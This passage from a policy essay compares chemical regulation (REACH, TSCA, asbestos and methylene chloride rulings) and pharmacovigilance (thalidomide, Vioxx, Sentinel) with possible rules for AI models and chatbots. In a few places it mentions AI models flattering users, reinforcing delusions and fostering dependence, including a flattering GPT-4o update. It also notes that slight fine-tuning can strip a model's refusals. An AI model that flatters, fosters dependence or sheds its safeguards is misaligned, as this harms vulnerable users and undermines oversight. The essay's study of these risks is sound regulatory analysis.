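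A threshold based on computing power doesn't account for more efficient training. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, so an equally capable model would fall below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for changes made after training, such as connecting a model to new tools or giving it more time to work on each answer.

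For slow harm to users, the most serious omission in the AI Act's compute threshold is how many people use a model. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and used by a thousand engineers is above the threshold, while a companion chatbot trained with a tenth as many operations and used by 50 million people is below it. That order is reasonable if the worry is a dangerous capability, which one person can misuse, but backwards if the worry is loneliness or dependence. The Act lets the Commission consider user numbers when it decides whether a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, but they do not trigger the duties automatically.

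A second scale, modeled on REACH's bands, could be based on regular users or total hours of use, with longer studies at each higher level. Companies already count their users, so the information would be easy to collect. But a popular app can go from one million users to 100 million before a one-year study is finished, whereas a chemical company usually has to build capacity before it can make a hundred times as much. The study would therefore have to start while the product was in a low band, so that the results were ready by the time it reached a high one.

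### A minimum data set for a model

Leigh Dodds's proposal for registering AI systems left open what the file should contain. A REACH dossier provides a starting point.

| In a REACH dossier | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| Identity and composition | The exact version, its standing instructions, the model it was built from and a summary of its training data |
| Uses, and uses advised against | Intended users and tasks, including whether children may use it |
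| Summaries of tests | Results for dangerous capabilities and common kinds of misbehaviour, with the number of attempts |
| Exposure | Expected number of users and how long they spend with it |
| Advice on safe use | Instructions for companies that build products on it |

By the rule of three, "no failures" means little until the reader knows whether the developer made a hundred attempts or a million.

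For delayed harm, the file should also state how long anyone has followed the model's users, or users of similar models, and which outcomes the researchers measured. For most models, the follow-up period would be a few weeks or nothing. A strict version of "no data, no market" would keep a new model off the market for years, until the study was finished and the model was obsolete. REACH does not go that far for chemicals, and its testing proposals are a better precedent. A developer could release a model once it had submitted a plan for a long-term study, with a deadline for results. Some users might be harmed before the results arrived, so this would suit harms that are likely to be mild or reversible better than catastrophic ones.

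The value of a file also depends on the quality of its tests. REACH requires companies to use recognised methods and follow good laboratory practice, so toxicologists can usually compare results from different laboratories. AI developers still choose many of their own tests. If a regulator demanded data before agreeing on methods, it might receive files that nobody could compare.

### Who would share data?

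Companies that register the same substance normally submit the hazard data together, through one lead company, while each reports its own uses and quantities. They may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals. A company that registers later must ask for the existing results and pay a share of the cost, and an owner who refuses to share an animal study can face a penalty. After 12 years, other companies may use the submitted summaries for registration without paying. Companies may not use these exchanges to discuss prices, sales or other market behaviour.

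This works because a molecule is the same whoever makes it. Two developers' models differ, so one company's test results are weak evidence of how often the other's model lies or gives dangerous advice. But if 20 companies run identical copies of an open-weight model, one set of tests on the weights could serve them all, although each company would still have to test its own instructions and filters.

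Companies could share studies of users more widely. If companion chatbots harm people by being available at any hour, the harm depends little on which company's model they use. Five companies could split the cost of a single five-year study and each contribute participants. REACH similarly lets a company use data on one chemical to predict the properties of a related one, a method called read-across, but the company has to justify the comparison. An AI company would likewise have to explain why its product resembled the ones in the study, and a much friendlier chatbot might not be similar enough.

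### Is a fine-tuned model a new substance?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often for a particular job. A regulator could not read a full dossier for every fine-tuned model, but if none were required, a developer could register a harmless model and then sell a dangerous version of it.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to changes in hazard, because a small amount of further training can make a model stop refusing to help with dangerous requests. Kirk and colleagues changed how attached people became to a model without retraining it, by adjusting its internal calculations while it ran.

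REACH's test for substances that vary in composition from batch to batch, such as those from plants or complex reactions, fits AI better. A company can register the batches as one substance if their hazardous properties do not differ significantly. Similarly, an AI developer could rerun a standard set of tests after each change to a model and update the existing file if the results stayed within agreed margins. Otherwise, it would need a new file. These tests would catch a loss of safeguards but probably not a gradual effect on users, so the file should also record any change that might affect users' attachment or dependence.

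A company that fine-tunes someone else's model resembles what REACH calls a downstream user. A downstream user generally relies on its supplier's safety assessment, but must make its own if it uses the chemical in a way the supplier did not cover. It must also tell the supplier about any new hazard it discovers. Under similar rules, a school that adapts a general model for ten-year-olds would have to assess the effects on them only if the original developer had not.

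### Models already in use

A phase-in like REACH's would hardly affect most AI models. The last deadline came 11 years after the regulation took effect, whereas GPT-5 was in ChatGPT for about six months. Even with a two-year deadline, developers would retire most existing models before having to submit any data. A deadline would work better if it applied to the service, such as ChatGPT, so that replacing the model did not reset the deadline. Open-weight models would need separate treatment because people can keep using copies indefinitely, and the original developer may have no contact with them.

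REACH lets a chemical company that leaves the market stop supplying data, with an exception for long-term risks. This rule would cause more trouble for AI because developers routinely retire models, so the exception would have to become the norm. After replacing a model, a developer would have to keep the old one available for testing and keep following the people who had used it.

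## What happened when the US government had to prove that a chemical was harmful?

The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) put the burden of proof on the EPA for chemicals already in use. The agency could ban these chemicals, order companies to test them, and review new chemicals before manufacture. It issued bans and test orders so rarely that Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

### What the 1976 law required

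A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and the agency could extend its review to 180 days. The company had to describe the chemical and its intended uses and hand over any test results it already had. The law did not require a standard set of safety tests, so reviewers often had to estimate a chemical's toxicity by comparing it to similar, better-known chemicals. If the EPA did not act before the deadline, the company could start production.

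The US law gave officials months to judge a chemical but often left them with little evidence. REACH has nearly the opposite weakness, because it requires data but lets sales begin before officials have evaluated the data.

The 1976 law did not require any review of chemicals already on sale. When the EPA drew up its first inventory in 1978, more than 62,000 chemicals were in commerce, including PFAS, and all of them could stay there. According to *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026), this "grandfathering" meant only that the law covered these chemicals, but many people mistook it for approval. Manufacturers then spent decades building processes and supply chains around chemicals that no official had assessed. Bergeson and Engler work at a law firm that advises the chemical industry, so this criticism of the old law does not come only from environmental groups.

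### Evidence before testing

Before the EPA could order tests on a chemical, it had to take three steps:

1. It had to show that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made large amounts of it and that much of this reached people or the environment.
2. It had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.
3. It had to write a regulation for that particular chemical, which usually took years.

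The agency needed evidence of risk before it could require companies to test for risk. It could instead show that exposure was widespread, but it had to document that separately for each chemical. *Ten Essential Elements in TSCA Reform* (Denison, 2009) reports that the agency required tests for about 200 chemicals in 32 years. Companies agreed to provide the data for about 60 of these without a formal rule. The 200 were about 1 in 300 of the chemicals on the original inventory. Many of the others may have been harmless, but Denison, then a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, points out that the lack of testing also prevented anyone from learning which ones were safe.

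The law also gave companies a reason not to look for harm. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that would cost the company $50 million in lost sales. Running the test would cost the company $6 million on average, while skipping it would cost nothing for now. TSCA required companies to report evidence of substantial risk, which was the duty at issue in the DuPont case, but this gave them another reason not to gather such evidence. The incentive didn't always prevent testing. DuPont and 3M tested PFAS on animals, and companies have other reasons to learn about their products, such as protecting their workers and avoiding lawsuits.

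The EPA also had to meet the same test for every kind of restriction under this part of the law. It had to show an unreasonable risk before it could even make a company monitor its releases of a chemical, although monitoring might have been the best way to find out whether there was such a risk.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case, because scientists had known long before 1976 that it causes lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

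Asbestos companies and others challenged the ban before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which struck most of it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court based its decision largely on a phrase in the law that required the EPA to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. The law listed the options, from a total ban down to measures such as warning labels. The judges held that the EPA should have started with the lightest option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved on to a heavier one only if the lighter ones were inadequate.

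The EPA had compared only two options, no further regulation and no asbestos at all. It had considered several timetables for a ban but had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace rules would save, because it believed that any exposure carried some risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. Assuming that no level of exposure is safe usually helps a regulator, but here it led the EPA to skip calculations it needed in court.

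The judges also faulted the agency for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Brakes accounted for most of the lives the ban was supposed to save, and the court said it might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes if the only dispute had been over the EPA's figures. But engineers the agency had consulted were unsure that asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe, particularly on cars designed for asbestos ones. For water pipes, the likely substitutes were ductile iron and PVC, and the EPA conceded that making either might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe.

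Cost was another objection. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives by 2000 for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The whole rule would have cost much less per life, between $2.2 million and $5.4 million, based on its total cost and the EPA's estimates of lives saved. A narrower ban might therefore have passed a cost test, but the EPA would still have had to do the missing work on alternatives and substitutes.

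Two of the judges' criticisms matter for any delayed harm. Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. The EPA had discounted each life from the date of exposure to asbestos, and the court said it should have used the date of injury. That change would have weakened the case for the ban, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for only 41% as much as preventing one today. The EPA had also counted only the lives saved over 13 years and treated all later ones as an unquantified extra. The judges objected that a 20-year-old starting work in the industry would still be at risk more than 30 years after the calculation ended. Counting the later lives would have strengthened the case for the ban.

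Hardly anyone doubted that asbestos was dangerous, but the EPA lost because it also had to prove that no less burdensome measure would be enough and that the substitutes were less harmful. These requirements were a bigger obstacle than the standard of proof. Denison writes that the government effectively had to prove risk "beyond all reasonable doubt", but the law required only "substantial evidence", which the court described as "something less than the weight of the evidence".

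The court sent the rule back for reconsideration, so the EPA could have done the missing analysis and tried again, but it chose not to. The ban survived only for uses that had already ended. Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that the EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the original law. Denison counts only five substances that the EPA restricted from 1976 to 2009, including PCBs, which Congress had directly ordered it to restrict.

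### The 2016 reform

Members of both parties supported the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Industry had come to support reform partly because states such as California and Washington were passing their own chemical laws, and companies preferred one national system.

| | 1976 law | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | The EPA could let the deadline pass without a finding | It must make a finding on each one before manufacture |
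| Tests | It had to write a regulation for each chemical | It can order tests directly if it explains why it needs them |
| Chemicals already in use | It had no duty to review them | It must choose chemicals to evaluate and restrict any unreasonable risks |
| Restrictions | It had to choose the least burdensome | It must do what is necessary to remove the unreasonable risk |

The burden of proof changed most for new chemicals. The EPA must now restrict a new chemical if it has too little information to judge it, so missing evidence counts against the company. Companies still don't have to submit a standard set of tests. For chemicals already in use, missing evidence still favours the company, because the EPA can restrict a chemical only after finding an unreasonable risk.

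The EPA must also defend its finding of risk in court. In 2024 it banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule and the finding of risk behind it, for errors of law and lack of substantial evidence. Congress had removed the words "least burdensome" from the law but kept the requirement for substantial evidence, which is stricter than the usual test for federal rules. The EPA had found unreasonable health risks in 47 of the 53 uses in 2020, during President Trump's first term, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026), so the result cannot be attributed only to an unusually strict EPA under President Biden.

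The EPA has had more success with asbestos. In 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common type. Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, while a union and health groups called it too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The EPA issued it 45 years after starting work on its first asbestos ban. But the judges did not consider whether the agency had enough evidence, so the ruling does not show that the reform made bans easier to defend. The ban also does not cover older asbestos, such as insulation already in buildings.

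### Delays and proposed changes

The EPA now takes much longer to review new chemicals. Bergeson and Engler report that it made more than 700 decisions a year before 2016 but averaged 185 a year from 2017 to 2024. The average review has taken 512 days, although the law allows no more than 180. The agency used to restrict about 24% of new chemicals and now restricts 85%. By these figures, the number it clears without restrictions has fallen from more than 500 a year to about 28.

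Industry complains that the EPA restricts chemicals because they could be hazardous, without considering whether anyone is likely to be exposed to a harmful amount. Companies submit fewer new chemicals as a result, and Bergeson and Engler say some prefer to launch them in Europe despite the tests that REACH requires. Delay also helps older chemicals keep their customers, even when a new one would be safer. But a higher rate of restriction could mean that the EPA is too cautious now or that it let too many chemicals through before. We can't tell which without evidence of how much harm the restrictions prevent.

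A lack of money and weak management also contributed. The EPA received no extra budget for its new duties until about 2023, according to Legal Planet. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA's New Chemicals Division did not follow most of the recommended practices for managing its performance.

Progress on chemicals already in use has been slower still. In almost ten years the EPA completed evaluations of 15 chemicals and issued final rules on five, and opponents challenged all five in court. Legal Planet cites an estimate that the backlog would take 1,500 years to clear even if the agency met every deadline. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* lists 14 more chemicals that need proposed rules and two existing rules that the EPA plans to amend. Changes of government have added to the delay. The first Trump administration judged each use of a chemical separately,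 the Biden administration switched to a single judgement on the whole chemical, and in September 2025 the second Trump administration proposed switching back. That proposal would also let the EPA leave out uses and exposures that it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for the EPA to extend its reviews of new chemicals, narrow restrictions on existing ones, and speed up approval of chemicals that certain other countries have already cleared (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). A Senate draft in February dealt mainly with new chemicals (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*). In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and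 campaigners urged senators not to weaken the law, saying that children would suffer. After Democrats won both houses in November, Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought Congress might act before January to renew the EPA's power to charge companies fees, but would probably not make larger changes by then.

### The case for the 1976 design

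The old system let companies introduce new chemicals cheaply and quickly, and its defenders can argue that this was also good for safety. Unlike medicines and pesticides, most industrial chemicals are not designed to affect the body, and even Denison accepts that it may have been reasonable in 1976 to expect most of them to be harmless. If most are harmless, fully testing each one would usually just confirm that, while delaying replacements for older, more dangerous chemicals. The EPA could instead concentrate on the few that looked suspicious.

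The argument depends on what kind of harm the tests catch, as some invented figures show. If tests cost $500,000 per chemical, testing 700 new chemicals a year would cost $350 million. If 1 in 100 were seriously harmful and the tests caught them all, each discovery would cost $50 million. That is too much if the typical harm is a skin rash that doctors would soon notice anyway, but worth it if the tests occasionally catch something like PFAS. Manufacturers agreed to pay more than $11 billion in PFAS settlements in 2023 alone, according to Legal Planet, which would fund more than 30 years of testing.

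Light review therefore makes most sense when harms are mild, quick to appear and easy to reverse. But regulators have to know which chemicals fit that description. Denison notes that experts thought several chemicals in consumer products, including some PFAS, were safely contained in plastics and coatings, but these chemicals are now in the bodies of almost everyone on earth.

### Would AI regulators have the same problems?

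Officials who review an AI model before release can learn more without the company's data than chemical reviewers could. Chemical reviewers could not complete a 90-day rat study within a 90-day review, but an agency with access to a model can send it thousands of requests in a week. Even the 30 days of access under the voluntary US arrangement for the most capable models may therefore be enough to find some dangerous capabilities. But to assess slow effects on users, officials would depend on whatever data the developer had already collected, much as the EPA did in 1976.

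A review that overran as badly as the EPA's would also hurt an AI company more than a chemical company. A 512-day review would last almost three times as long as GPT-5 was in ChatGPT, so the model under review would be obsolete before the agency decided. Legislators would have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, as chemicals were under the 1976 law, an understaffed agency will approve models it has not examined. If the company has to keep waiting, the agency can keep a product off the market without ever finding anything wrong with it.

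The circular testing rule could easily reappear in AI law. A regulator might be allowed to order a long-term study of a chatbot only after showing that it probably harms users. The evidence on companion chatbots is too mixed to show that, and the developers hold the usage records that could improve the evidence. A rule based on exposure would work better for chatbots than it did for chemicals, because a chatbot with 100 million users would meet almost any threshold.

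Denison also proposed matching the strength of the evidence required to the severity of the measure. For AI, wide use alone could justify an order to study users, reasonable suspicion could justify warnings or limits, and stronger evidence could justify withdrawal. Regulators could then have possible harms investigated with less proof, without it becoming easy to ban a product. Developers would need a duty to investigate, because if they only had to report evidence of harm, they could comply by shutting down their own research on users.

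It is harder for a company to keep a model's behavior unknown than a chemical's effects. Few people could test PFOA in 1975, but anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for flattery or bad advice and publish the results. A model's slow effects on its users are easier to keep unknown, because outsiders do not know who used which model or for how long.

Grandfathering existing AI models would probably do less lasting damage than grandfathering 62,000 chemicals did, because most models, apart from open-weight ones, soon go out of use. But even temporary leniency toward old products can be harmful. If a new model flatters users less than the one it replaces, each month of review keeps people on the worse model, though the delay may be worthwhile if the new model can help someone make a weapon. Officials therefore need to compare a new model with what people would otherwise use, as the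 Fifth Circuit wanted the EPA to do with brakes.

An agency that wanted to withdraw an AI product would find it hard to make the same comparison. Under a rule like the one in the asbestos case, it would have to estimate how much warnings, age checks and time limits would help, and whether users would move to another chatbot. These are sensible questions, but the agency would be badly placed to answer them, whereas the company could randomly assign some users a daily time limit and have results within months. REACH already makes companies analyse the alternatives when they seek authorisation for a dangerous chemical, and an AI law could require the same of AI companies once a regulator had shown reasonable grounds for concern.

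## How are harmful medicines found after approval, and would the same methods work for AI?

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines already in use, works best when a harm is rare without the drug and follows soon after it. It works badly when a drug slowly increases the number of cases of a common condition, such as heart attacks. Many of the suspected delayed harms from AI, such as loneliness and depression, would also be hard to find because they are common without it.

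### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told the company he suspected the drug was causing babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany within two weeks. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died.

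Thalidomide did its damage during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and the result was visible at birth, months later. Yet Lenz's warning came about three years after the first affected babies were born, partly because nobody was collecting cases. A doctor who saw one such baby had no obvious place to report it and might never hear of the others.

The United States largely escaped thalidomide's harms because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for more safety data. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time, much as companies later could with new chemicals under the original TSCA. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval, provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, and report side effects discovered later to the agency. In 1964 Britain introduced the Yellow Card Scheme,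 through which doctors report suspected side effects.

### From a report to a withdrawal

The process that grew out of these reforms has four steps:

1. A doctor, patient or manufacturer reports a suspected side effect.
2. Analysts look for safety signals, such as a drug that has more reports of a particular event than they would expect.
3. Researchers test the signal, usually by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not.
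4. If the harm looks real, the regulator and the company add a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it.

People can report a suspected harm without proving that the medicine caused it. This makes reporting easy, but it also means that many reports describe coincidences.

A common way to find a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares an event's share of the reports on one product with its share of the reports on all other products. In this invented example, the event is liver failure.

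| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other products | c = 100 | d = 19,900 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Liver failure makes up 30 of 1,000 reports on the product, or 3%, and 100 of 20,000 reports on the others, or 0.5%. Dividing 3% by 0.5% gives 6. At the others' rate, the product would have about five reports of liver failure instead of 30. Under a widely used rule of thumb, analysts look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders can make such comparisons too, since the FDA publishes data from its reports. *OpenVigil FDA* (Böhm, von Hehn and colleagues, 2016) presents a web tool for doing so.

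The 1,000 in the calculation are reports, not patients, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that the product makes liver failure six times as likely. The ratio would be 6 whether the 30 cases came from 10,000 users (3 in 1,000) or 10 million (3 in a million).

The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If a television programme about nausea prompts another 1,000 people to report nausea from the product, liver failure falls to 1.5% of the product's reports and the ratio drops to 3. A programme about liver failure would raise the ratio.

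### Most side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was lower in general practice, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

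Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives a very uncertain estimate. If 6% of cases reach the regulator, 30 reports imply 500 cases. But the middle half of the studies found that 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so 30 reports could mean anything from about 170 cases to 1,500.

Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio because people fail to report some kinds of event more often than others. If they under-reported every kind equally, the shares would stay the same. Doctors have to suspect the drug before they report an event, and they are more likely to do so when the event is strange or comes the day after the first dose. They have little reason to report a heart attack in a 65-year-old who has been taking a painkiller for two years. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon,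 Costa and colleagues, 2023) begins from an earlier review in which under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and believed about it.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 for arthritis and pain. Its selling point was that it damaged the stomach less than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 20 of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The article reporting the trial in 2000 counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck explained the difference between the groups by arguing that naproxen had protected people's hearts. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the results could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

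The FDA added information about the heart attacks to the label in 2002, and sales continued. The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people over three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

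Regulators could probably have acted sooner. Jüni and colleagues (2004, *The Lancet*) combined the randomised trials of Vioxx in the order they finished and found that the excess of heart attacks was already statistically significant by the end of 2000. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from clinical trials to everyone who took the drug.

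Merck and the article on the placebo trial both maintained that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. The claim mattered in court because many of the people suing Merck had taken Vioxx for less than 18 months. In 2006 the company disclosed that the article had described one statistical test but reported the result of another. The test described in the article gave a p-value of 0.07 for a change in risk over time, not the reported 0.01, which put it above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed the statement about 18 months.

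The correction did not prove that the harm began at once. During the first 18 months, the rate of these events was 1.18 times as high on Vioxx as on the placebo, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.64 to 2.15 times, a range that includes both no effect and a doubling. The arthritis trial had found a difference in only about nine months, although its patients took a higher dose and the comparison was with naproxen rather than a placebo. A gap between two groups that appears late may therefore mean that the harm takes time to develop, or only that there were too few cases to detect it earlier. For the same reason, a three-month chatbot trial that finds no harm does not prove that three months of use is safe.

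### Searching health records

Vioxx showed the limits of waiting for reports. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system to search health data for harm. The system, now called Sentinel, leaves the records with insurers and health systems. The FDA sends them a program to run on their data, and they return mainly totals. Because an insurer's records include both prescriptions and hospital visits, analysts can calculate what share of the people who took a drug later fell ill, which they can't do from reports alone.

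The blood thinner dabigatran shows that reports of side effects can raise the right question but suggest the wrong answer. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding from it than from warfarin, the drug it was meant to replace. But doctors had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. When FDA staff counted cases using a pilot version of Sentinel, they found that bleeding in the gut and brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients had mixed results: dabigatran users had fewer brain bleeds but more bleeding in the gut.

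Records also leave out anything that doesn't bring people to a doctor or a pharmacy, and patients who get a new drug often differ from those who stay on the old one.

### Plans, periodic reports and unfinished studies

In the EU, a company that applies to sell a new medicine submits a risk management plan. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and missing information, such as the effects of years of use, along with the studies and precautions the company proposes for each. Precautions can be strict, as with thalidomide, which returned to the US market in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that requires pregnancy tests and contraception.

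Companies also send regulators periodic safety reports. In the EU, these are due by default every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. On that schedule, OpenAI would have filed one report on GPT-5 before removing it from ChatGPT, so AI reports, like REACH-style deadlines, would have to be tied to the service rather than to each model.

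Companies often finish promised studies late or never. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, looked at the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had attached 85 commitments to do further studies, and five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. An unfinished study is not always overdue, because some take more than five years, but doctors were prescribing these drugs in the meantime without the results.

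This weakens the case for letting a developer release a model once it has submitted a plan for a long-term study, an idea borrowed from REACH. After approval, a company gains little by finishing the study quickly and may lose sales if the result is bad. Missing the study's deadline would need to have a consequence, such as a ban on signing up new users until the results arrive, that takes effect unless the regulator decides otherwise.

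### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the physician Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would involve by matching five practices from drug safety with counterparts for AI.

| Practice | For a medicine | For an AI system |
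|---|---|---|
| Study after approval | A wider range of patients, followed for longer | Data from other hospitals and later dates, and effects on staff and patients |
| Case reports | Drug, dose, batch number, other drugs taken | Version, hardware, how the system processed the data, what led up to the error |
| Shared vocabulary | A standard medical dictionary for side effects | Standard terms for data, models and their evaluation |
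| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again, and see what happens | Reproduce the error, then test one component at a time |
| Telling people | A leaflet that lists side effects by frequency | A similar document, which also says which groups nobody has tested |

These proposals fit a program that reads X-rays in a hospital. The hospital knows which version it runs, a trained person sees each result, and an error is usually a wrong answer about one patient. Finding the cause of an error may be easier than with a drug, since engineers can run the same image through the program repeatedly without hurting anyone.

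A general-purpose chatbot lacks most of this. Nobody prescribes it, so no professional knows the user's history or sees them again in three months. Users would have to report harms themselves. Britain's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports from patients, and *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) found that these could add new signals of possible harm to those from professionals. But someone whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion, unlike a patient with a rash, may be the last to notice that something is wrong, so relatives, teachers and therapists would need a way to report too.

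Chatbots also have no agreed list of adverse events. People might report the same harm as "dependence", "overuse" or "attachment". In the invented liver example, if the 30 reports were split evenly among six names, while the reports on other products all used one of those names, the ratio for that name would fall from 6 to 1. The signal would disappear even though the same number of people were harmed.

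Even with perfect labels, the proportional reporting ratio can miss a harm that products share, because it compares them with one another. If every companion chatbot makes people lonelier to the same degree, each will have a ratio close to 1. Analysts would have to compare chatbots with something else, such as video games or social media, which may also cause loneliness.

Users rarely know which version of a model they were using at a given time, but the company does, so a reporting button inside the app could attach the version automatically. Analysts would still have to choose between pooling reports across versions, which could hide a fault in one version, and separating them, which would leave few reports on each.

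The most useful evidence is in the conversation logs that developers hold. As with Sentinel, a regulator could send questions to AI companies and receive only totals, without reading anyone's conversations. But an insurer's records cover both the drug a patient took and a later heart attack, while chatbot logs mainly record use of the chatbot. They can show that someone talked to it for five hours a day, but not that the person stopped seeing friends or failed an exam, unless the person mentioned it. Measuring the rate of harm would require linking accounts to surveys, school results or medical records. Many users would object, and linking their records without consent could itself do harm.

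### What AI companies can do that drug companies cannot

Unlike a drug company, which rarely knows whether a patient took the pill, an AI company can record every message with its time and model version. It therefore does not have to rely on people's guesses about their own use.

An AI company can also run randomised experiments at almost no cost. In a holdback experiment, the company gives a new feature to most users but withholds it from a small, randomly chosen group, sometimes for a year or more. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feature is the likely cause. A drug company would struggle to do this once a drug was on sale, because patients in the control group could ask their doctors for the drug.

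ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so one in a hundred would have been five million people. In the earlier example, a 90-day trial needed nearly five million people in each of two equal groups to detect the delayed rise in depression, so five million would be more than enough here. The company could not interview them all, but it could survey a random 50,000 from each group every six months. It would need fewer people than the 90-day trial because more of the harm would have time to appear.

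Holdback experiments can show the effect of a single feature, such as memory or a friendlier voice, but not the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, because both groups use it. Some people in the control group would also get the feature from a competitor. A company should not withhold a fix for a dangerous fault, and people ought to know that they are in an experiment on their well-being. Unless a regulator had registered the experiment in advance, the company running it could keep a bad result to itself, and would have the same reasons to do so as DuPont.

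The last step, taking a product off the market, can be very fast for a hosted model. OpenAI replaced its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for about four and a half years after the arthritis trial ended.

### Reporting duties and databases in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or education, to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a probable link to the system, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk already have to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

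Under the Act, a serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify, but a million people each becoming slightly lonelier would not, because nobody could identify the day it happened or establish a probable link in any one case. This makes the Act narrower than drug reporting, which accepts suspected links.

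State laws in the US are also biased towards sudden events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report similar events.

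California's law on companion chatbots comes closer to pharmacovigilance. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. But a company that became better at recognising distress would report more referrals, so a state official who compared two companies by these numbers might conclude that the more careful one was more dangerous.

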